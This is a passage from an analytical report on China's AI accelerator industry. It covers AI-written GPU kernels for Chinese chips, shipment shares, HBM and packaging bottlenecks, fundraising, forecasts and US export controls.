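*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and MetaX, gave AI models 45 working CUDA kernels to rewrite for MetaX's chips. The models could revise their code over many rounds, using errors and timings from earlier attempts.

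| Study | AI system | Chip | Correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | AutoKernel | Nvidia A100 | 87% | About the same as PyTorch |
| Zang and colleagues | AutoKernel | Iluvatar CoreX | 25% | — |
| Cheng and colleagues | MusaCoder (27 billion parameters) | Moore Threads | 92.4% within eight attempts | 12.5% beat PyTorch by more than 10% |
| Cheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Moore Threads | 92.0% within eight attempts | 5.7% beat PyTorch by more than 10% |
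| Du and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MetaX | 97.8% | 8 times the original code, on average |

The low result for Iluvatar CoreX does not prove that its chips are much harder to program than the others. AutoKernel is a specialised system, and the study found that such systems can perform far worse on chips not made by Nvidia. The test was also stricter than KernelBench, which checks each task with one input size. Still, AutoKernel was tested on the same 110 operations on both chips, so a customer should not assume that a tool that works on Nvidia chips will work on others.

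MetaX's eightfold speedup is less impressive than it looks. An AI model wrote the original CUDA kernels, which may not have been tuned, so they were easier to improve on. The 45 kernels also did not include matrix multiplication or attention, which take up most of a language model's computing time.

AI-written code still falls short on these large calculations. In a separate test on Nvidia's A100, Zang and colleagues asked AI to replace routines from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, wrote correct replacements for 94% of them, but these ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's. The models in the study date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

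One kernel's effect on the whole model depends on how much of the total time it takes:

new total time = 1 − share + share ÷ speedup

Du and colleagues made one SGLang kernel 4.78 times as fast on an Nvidia H200, but the time to answer users fell by less than 1% in most tests. The formula implies that the kernel had taken up only about 1% of that time. A missing or badly written kernel can add much more time than this one saved. If a kernel takes 1% of the time on Nvidia's chip and runs 20 times slower on another, the whole model takes 19% longer. AI is therefore most useful for writing the hundreds of minor kernels, while expert engineers work on the few that matter most.

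The cost is very low. The whole study by Zang and colleagues used about 15 billion tokens and $20,000, or $1.33 per million tokens. Specialised systems needed 4.99 million tokens for each working kernel:

4.99 × $1.33 ≈ $6.60

PyTorch has more than 900 basic operations, so at that price AI could write kernels for all of them for about $6,000 in total. Even if an unfamiliar chip made each working kernel ten times as expensive, the total would be a little over half a year's pay for one MetaX researcher. The company would still need engineers to check the results and write the kernels that AI could not.

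Much of the remaining difficulty is that AI models have seen little code for Chinese chips. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks and found large differences between platforms. Prompts tailored to the type of kernel clearly helped on Huawei's and Google's chips. In *AscendCraft* (2026), the AI first writes in a simpler language, then converts the result into Ascend code through a series of steps with strict rules. Chip makers can also publish more examples and manuals. MetaX has released more than 500 documents, and Moore Threads made MusaCoder free to download in June, according to 钟's *摩尔线程开源 MusaCoder* (2026).

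For inference with popular models, then, dependence on CUDA is probably the limit that money can remove most easily. A company can pay for the engineers, the AI and the test machines without anyone's permission. But *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) points out that each new family of models brings new kinds of attention and new ways of choosing experts, which engineers must again fit to Huawei's chips. Every other platform needs the same repeated work.

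### Too many platforms?

China now has at least seven of these platforms. Besides those of the listed GPU makers, Huawei has CANN, Cambricon has BANG and Enflame has its own. A developer who tunes a kernel for one platform usually has to redo much of the work for another.

The cost per chip is highest for small companies. Suppose a good platform needs 500 engineers at MetaX's average pay, or about 380 million yuan a year. That is about 250 yuan per chip for Huawei if it makes the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026. It is about 5,900 yuan per card for a company that sells 65,000 a year, as Enflame did in 2025, and nearly half of Enflame's average price. Developers also prefer to learn the platform with the most users, which gives Huawei another advantage. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source.

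Some of the smaller platforms, however, are less separate than others. MUSA, MXMACA and Iluvatar CoreX's software all resemble CUDA, so a program that runs on one should need fewer changes to run on another than to run on CANN. Triton and vLLM reduce the differences further. The four companies could save money by sharing more of their libraries, but their chips differ enough that each would still have to tune its own main kernels.

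A more serious problem for Chinese GPU makers is that large buyers have little need for CUDA compatibility. Cao (2026) reports in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* that China's technology giants are pursuing specialised chips over general-purpose GPUs. Alibaba and Baidu already design their own. A company that runs a few models for hundreds of millions of users needs relatively few kernels and can afford to write them for any chip, so it gains little from being able to run 6,000 CUDA applications. Compatibility is more useful to universities, hospitals and smaller firms, which have a wide variety of old code and few engineers to convert it, but they buy far fewer chips.

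Cheap AI coding may weaken the listed GPU makers' competitive position. It helps them replace CUDA, but it also helps Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu write software for chips designed very differently from Nvidia's. Easy migration from CUDA is one of the main reasons to choose a Chinese GPU over a more specialised chip, and that advantage shrinks as AI gets better at writing kernels for both kinds of chip.

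## How fast can China's AI compute grow, and how much does the new money change it?

Suppliers shipped about 2.01 million AI accelerators to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, according to the research company IDC. IDC's growth rates imply a total of about 1.90 million a year earlier, so shipments grew by only roughly 5%. But Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000, or 34% of the total, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Other suppliers' shipments nearly doubled, from about 690,000 to 1.33 million.

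### Which companies sold the chips?

GPU shipments fell by 26% to 991,000, while other accelerators rose by nearly 80% to 1.016 million and outsold GPUs for the first time, Yicai reports from IDC's figures. This looks like bad news for the listed GPU makers, but Nvidia accounts for the whole decline:

- First half of 2025: 991,000 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.34 million GPUs, including 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million from Nvidia
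- First half of 2026: 991,000 GPUs, including 678,000 from Nvidia

Combined shipments from the other GPU makers therefore rose from about 130,000 to 313,000. This group includes AMD and the Chinese company Hygon as well as the four listed companies. Rounding makes the first number uncertain, but shipments at least doubled, so they grew faster than shipments of specialised chips.

Press accounts of IDC's report give no separate shipment figures for MetaX, Biren or Iluvatar CoreX. 南方都市报's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) puts Moore Threads' shipments at 50,000 to 100,000 and lists the company after Hygon, which shipped about 60,000. If the list is ordered by shipments, Moore Threads shipped 50,000 to 70,000.

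We can use that range to estimate the other three. Moore Threads earned about 1.69 billion yuan from data-centre products in the half-year, according to *国产AI芯片大卖，上半年谁真正赚到了钱？* (半导体产业纵横, 2026). That is 24,000 to 34,000 yuan per accelerator, including the servers and networks sold with it. For the table, we assume that MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX earned about the same per chip.

| Supplier | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Share |
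|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Moore Threads | 50,000 to 70,000 | about 3% |
| MetaX | 39,000 to 55,000 (estimate) | 2% to 3% |
| Biren | 37,000 to 51,000 (estimate) | 2% to 3% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 28,000 to 39,000 (estimate) | 1% to 2% |

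Iluvatar CoreX sells mostly inference chips, which tend to be cheaper, so it may have shipped more than this. Together the four listed companies probably shipped 155,000 to 215,000 accelerators, or 8% to 11% of the market. Huawei shipped about three times as many.

### How much computing power was that?

Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. For these chips, dividing TPP by the H100's 15,800 gives the same answer:

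H100-equivalents = number of chips × TPP ÷ 15,800

Huawei's 572,000 chips come to 290,000 H100-equivalents if they were all Ascend 950s and 460,000 if they were all 910Cs. Moore Threads' chips come to 25,000 to 35,000 if its S5000 has a TPP of 8,000. MetaX still sold mainly the C500 in this period, which would give it 10,000 to 14,000. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX don't publish enough about their current chips to calculate a proper figure. If their chips fall between the H20 and the S5000 in performance, the four companies other than Huawei together delivered about 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

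IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they include the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), so the total computing power of the 678,000 chips is very uncertain. They were worth about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, and 1.5 million if all were B200s. Nvidia's 34% share of the chips may therefore represent anywhere from a small minority to more than half of China's new computing power.

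Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that the 2026 chips will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If all the 2025 chips were 910Cs, they were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. On that assumption, the number of chips grows by 88% but their computing power grows by only about 36%, because the new 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Computing power grows somewhat faster if the 2025 output included weaker, older chips.

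China's share of the world's new AI compute is probably shrinking, even though its chip output is growing quickly by most standards. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei is making all year.

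### The scarcest part sets the output

A shortage of processor dies, memory or packaging stops production, however much there is of the other two. In a simple model, the number of accelerators is the smallest of:

- good logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator
- packaging slots, each of which is the capacity to assemble one accelerator

Consider a year's production in China using only Chinese HBM. Each accelerator has two dies of 400 square millimetres and four HBM stacks.

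**Logic dies.** If phone chips take half of the 20,000 advanced wafers a month in the *Nikkei* estimate, 10,000 are left for accelerators. At the worst of the defect rates discussed earlier, those wafers would yield 640,000 good dies a month, or 7.68 million a year. That is enough for 3.84 million accelerators at two dies each.

**HBM.** Epoch AI's model implies about 1.5 million Chinese stacks in 2026, enough for 375,000 accelerators.

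There is no reliable public count of Chinese packaging slots, so we assume 1.5 million, roughly equal to Huawei's expected output. One in five accelerators fails during packaging.

The supply of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production the most. It is enough for China to assemble 375,000 accelerators, of which 300,000 work. Actual shipments are several times higher because most Chinese accelerators still use stockpiled foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory.

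The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Working accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 million | 375,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Twice the wafers | 7.68 million | 375,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Twice the packaging slots | 3.84 million | 375,000 | 3.0 million | 300,000 |
| Packaging losses cut from 20% to 10% | 3.84 million | 375,000 | 1.5 million | 337,500 |
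| Twice the HBM | 3.84 million | 750,000 | 1.5 million | 600,000 |
| Six times the HBM | 3.84 million | 2.25 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Six times the HBM, twice the packaging slots | 3.84 million | 2.25 million | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

HBM supply limits output at first, so spending on wafers or packaging slots adds nothing. Reducing packaging losses helps immediately, because each failed accelerator wastes four HBM stacks. Spending on HBM raises output proportionally until packaging becomes the limit. After that, more HBM doesn't help without more packaging slots.

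The model also explains why designers bid so hard for memory. Suppose an accelerator uses four HBM stacks, sells for $15,000 and costs $5,000 to make excluding the HBM. A designer with spare dies can pay up to $2,500 per stack and still break even, but has no reason to buy another die. If every designer has money and no extra stacks are available, the price of a stack can rise towards $2,500 with no increase in output.

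But a high enough price could lead CXMT to make more HBM in place of ordinary memory. Its revenue is about 30 billion yuan a month, or about 100,000 yuan per wafer if it processes about 300,000 wafers a month. At 18 HBM stacks per wafer, CXMT would need about 5,600 yuan ($820) per stack to match that revenue, before the extra cost of stacking and testing. Doubling China's output by adding 1.5 million stacks would take 83,000 wafers a year and cost CXMT about 8.3 billion yuan in lost sales of ordinary memory.

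The listed GPU makers have raised nearly four times that much, so on these figures they could afford to pay CXMT to switch. The obstacles are CXMT's low yields, its limited stacking equipment and the larger customers ahead of the GPU makers in the queue.

Some designers may be limited by logic manufacturing capacity. *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (思博, 2026) cites an unnamed institution's estimate that China needs about 4.2 million domestic AI chips in 2026, while SMIC's N+2 process can supply about 2.6 million. By the same estimate, Huawei has reserved about 43% of that capacity under a five-year contract and Cambricon has 9% to 11%, which leaves about 1.2 million chips for everyone else. Companies with new money can bid only for capacity that is not already under contract, so Huawei's contract makes this year's IPO money less useful than the total capacity suggests.

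### What the suppliers have raised

Memory makers and foundries can use the money they raise to increase the supply of scarce parts, but that money usually takes longer to produce results than money raised by chip designers.

CXMT is now a listed company (Parekh, 2026, *China’s CXMT’s #4 HBM rank, & Apple iPhone bid*). In its December 2025 prospectus, it sought to raise 29.5 billion yuan, nearly as much as the four GPU makers have raised between them. It planned to spend 7.5 billion on upgrading production lines, 13 billion on improving its DRAM technology and 9 billion on longer-term research. The total is about one month of CXMT's current revenue, so the memory boom has helped its finances far more than the listing has.

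SMIC's Shanghai listing in July 2020 shows how long new money can take to affect a foundry's output. SMIC raised about 53 billion yuan, partly for its most advanced production line. Three years later, in August 2023, Huawei released its Mate 60 phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. SMIC had started building the line before the listing, and at the time it could still buy some equipment that US and Dutch rules now bar it from buying.

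The largest sum comes from the government. The third phase of the state chip fund, Big Fund III, began in May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), which credits Reuters.

| Source of money | Amount (billion yuan) | Main purpose | Likely time to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed GPU makers, 2025–26 | 32 (net) | New chips, software, supplies | 1 to 3 years for a new chip |
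| CXMT's listing, 2026 | 29.5 (sought) | DRAM lines and research | 1 to 3 years, longer for research |
| SMIC's listing, 2020 | 53 | Advanced line, research, working capital | 3 years to a 7 nm phone chip |
| Hua Hong's listing, 2023 | 21 | Mainly a plant for older nodes | 1 to 2 years |
| SMIC's yearly investment | about 50 | Plant and equipment | 2 to 3 years |
| Big Fund III, 2024 | 344 | Shares in foundries, memory and equipment makers | 2 to 10 years |

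The times for new spending are estimates based on the companies' own schedules and on waits of up to two years for machines.

The state fund is nearly 11 times as large as everything the listed GPU makers have raised. Foundries' lack of capital can't be the only reason advanced wafers are scarce, because the government could have solved that problem by now. Its money should help most where the suppliers are Chinese and still learning, as in etching machines, materials and HBM stacking. Even so, *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will reach only 66% self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035.

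### What forecasters expect

Estimates for 2025 alone range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. The US Commerce Department gave the low figure in June 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites both that figure and one of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The high figure was SemiAnalysis' projection for Huawei, according to The Decoder, and it included accelerators built from stockpiled TSMC dies.

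McGuire's forecast has two cases. The median case starts from the highest public estimates for Huawei and assumes further growth, and the high case doubles it. McGuire then multiplies the number of chips by their TPP. Epoch AI instead adds up the accelerators that each source of memory could support.

Two banks forecast output for all Chinese designers. *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求* (王, 2026), a BOCOM International report, forecasts 5 million accelerators in 2027 in its base case. Morgan Stanley expects 4.8 million, according to 南方都市报. Both expect more advanced wafers and better Chinese memory.

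| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | China, 2025 | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Huawei, 2026 and 2027 | 1 million, then 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Huawei, 2026 and 2027 | 2 million, then 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 million |
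| Institution cited by 思博 | by October 2026 | SMIC's N+2 process, 2026 | 2.6 million |
| 王 | September 2026 | All Chinese designers, 2027 | 5 million |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | All Chinese designers, 2027 | 4.8 million |

The forecasts differ mostly because they count different things. A forecast limited to accelerators that use Chinese HBM gives a few hundred thousand. Including foreign stockpiles and chips without HBM brings Huawei alone above a million. Counting dies instead of accelerators also causes confusion, since each 910C contains two dies.

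IDC's figure of 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026 is already more than half of McGuire's median for the year. To reach Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would have to make about 930,000 in the second half. That looks difficult because the estimate includes 320,000 of the 950DT, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, expects large-scale supply of 950DT systems only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 思博. Without the 950DT, Epoch AI's estimate falls to about 1.2 million, close to twice the first-half figure.

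The banks' forecasts for 2027 are ambitious but possible. Chinese designers shipped at most 1.33 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, or about 2.7 million a year at that pace. Reaching 4.8 million would take growth of about 80%, somewhat less than they managed in the past year. But they achieved the past year's growth partly with stockpiled foreign dies and memory, which are running out. Morgan Stanley assumes that CXMT and SMIC will replace them in time.

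If the 4.8 million chips are about as powerful as Huawei's current chips, they will provide as much computing power as 2.4 to 2.8 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone.

### Why market shares can mislead

Many analysts forecast China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rather than its output. Morgan Stanley expects the domestic share of China's AI chips to rise from 35% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030. The bank had earlier forecast 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. The research firm Bernstein forecasts 55% by 2027, according to Forkast.

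Chinese suppliers' market share can rise even if their output doesn't. The 1.33 million chips from suppliers other than Nvidia made up 66% of the market in the first half of 2026. They would have made up 52% if Nvidia's sales had not fallen from a year earlier.

Analysts also measure different markets. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, with Chinese chip companies at 56% and the internet companies' own chips at 23%. Morgan Stanley's 45% for the same year is probably a share of spending, or of what customers would buy if they could, because it is far below the domestic share IDC found by counting chips.

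A high overall share can also hide a low share of the hardest work, as Li (2026) pointed out in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Since 15 January 2026 the US government has considered licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the terms. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which allows the H200 but not the B200. The exporter may send China at most half as many chips as it has sold to US customers. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must keep banned users from using the chips remotely.

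McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have equaled about 3 million H100s, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026.

H200 sales to China have been tiny by comparison. Nvidia executives said they brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue, 南方都市报 reports. 王 forecasts that this revenue will reach $375 billion in Nvidia's current financial year. One per cent of that would buy about 125,000 H200s at $30,000 each, or about 60,000 in six months. Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted must therefore be other models. Some may have reached China unofficially, and Xu says it is hard to measure Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

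Chinese designers have so far kept the customers they might have lost to the H200. If both governments allowed large H200 sales, those customers could leave quickly, especially the ones who train models. The GPU makers would be more exposed than Huawei because their customers' code still resembles CUDA code.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

When McGuire wrote, US rules still let Chinese companies rent American AI chips in foreign data centres. The main part of the November 2026 rule restricts such rentals. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the rule's implications for the industry and for competition with China.

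A company that can no longer train its models on rented chips in, say, Malaysia has to find computing power in China, use less of it or evade the rule. Some of that demand will go to Chinese accelerators. Rental prices for Nvidia GPUs were rising by 18 November, according to a Yicai headline, but that was only two days after the rule was published, too soon to attribute the increase to it.

Domestic designers already have more orders than they can fill. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported that demand for computing power was more than ten times supply and that some deliveries would take over a year. The tenfold figure probably overstates real need, since customers in a shortage tend to order from several suppliers at once. The estimate of demand for 4.2 million chips and a supply of 2.6 million is more plausible. But some of the demand clearly comes from working services. The model developer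 Zhipu says it runs all the online traffic for one of its models, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 100,000 Chinese chips.

The new rule therefore increases demand for chips, which lets designers charge more and makes their sales safer. It raises the amount of computing power China produces only if suppliers respond to the higher prices by producing more.

### Does the money keep designers alive or just raise prices?

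There are good arguments for both.

Stock-market money could keep GPU designers in business until China has more wafers and HBM, much as Cambricon's share sales kept it going until customers came. Biren spent 804 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, more than its gross profit of 527 million. Its two share sales raised nearly 12 billion yuan, enough to pay for research at that rate for about seven years even if it sold nothing.

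Moore Threads and MetaX need this protection less because each made a gross profit larger than its research budget in the same period. Their share sales mainly pay for inventory and deposits.

The four listed GPU makers have to compete for scarce parts with much richer buyers. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 450,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips for over 47.5 billion yuan, one and a half times what the four companies have raised together. Other chip designers are also seeking funds. Baidu's Kunlunxin reportedly wants a valuation of about $50 billion when it lists. Selling a tenth of itself at that price would raise about as much as the four companies have raised.

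As with wafers, any HBM that a listed GPU maker wins would otherwise have gone into someone else's accelerator. To see whether China gains from the change, we can compare TPP per stack:

| Accelerator | TPP | HBM stacks | TPP per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 8,000 | 5 (if it uses HBM2E) | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 6 | about 2,600 |

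The comparison is rough because the HBM stacks are of different generations, but it suggests that moving HBM from Huawei to Moore Threads would leave China's total computing power about the same or slightly lower. A better chip design could change that. If Moore Threads' next chip gets twice the TPP from each stack, the same memory will support twice as much training, though not twice as much text generation.

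For 2026 and most of 2027, the argument about prices is stronger. Designers' money can add a little output by reducing waste, and perhaps more by paying CXMT to make HBM, but most of their spending on supplies only determines who gets the parts. The four companies account for about a tenth of the market by number of chips and less by computing power, so their money would have only a small effect on the national total even if every chip they sold added to it.

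The case for using the money to survive gets stronger later if supply grows as the banks expect. Bernstein forecasts that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028. This seems optimistic, since a machine ordered now may not make useful wafers before 2029. But if Bernstein is right, chip designers will compete for customers instead of parts, probably by cutting prices. A company with several billion yuan left could survive that and offer buyers an alternative to Huawei. A company that had spent its money on expensive wafers and memory in 2026 would be selling old chips that were expensive to make while prices fell.
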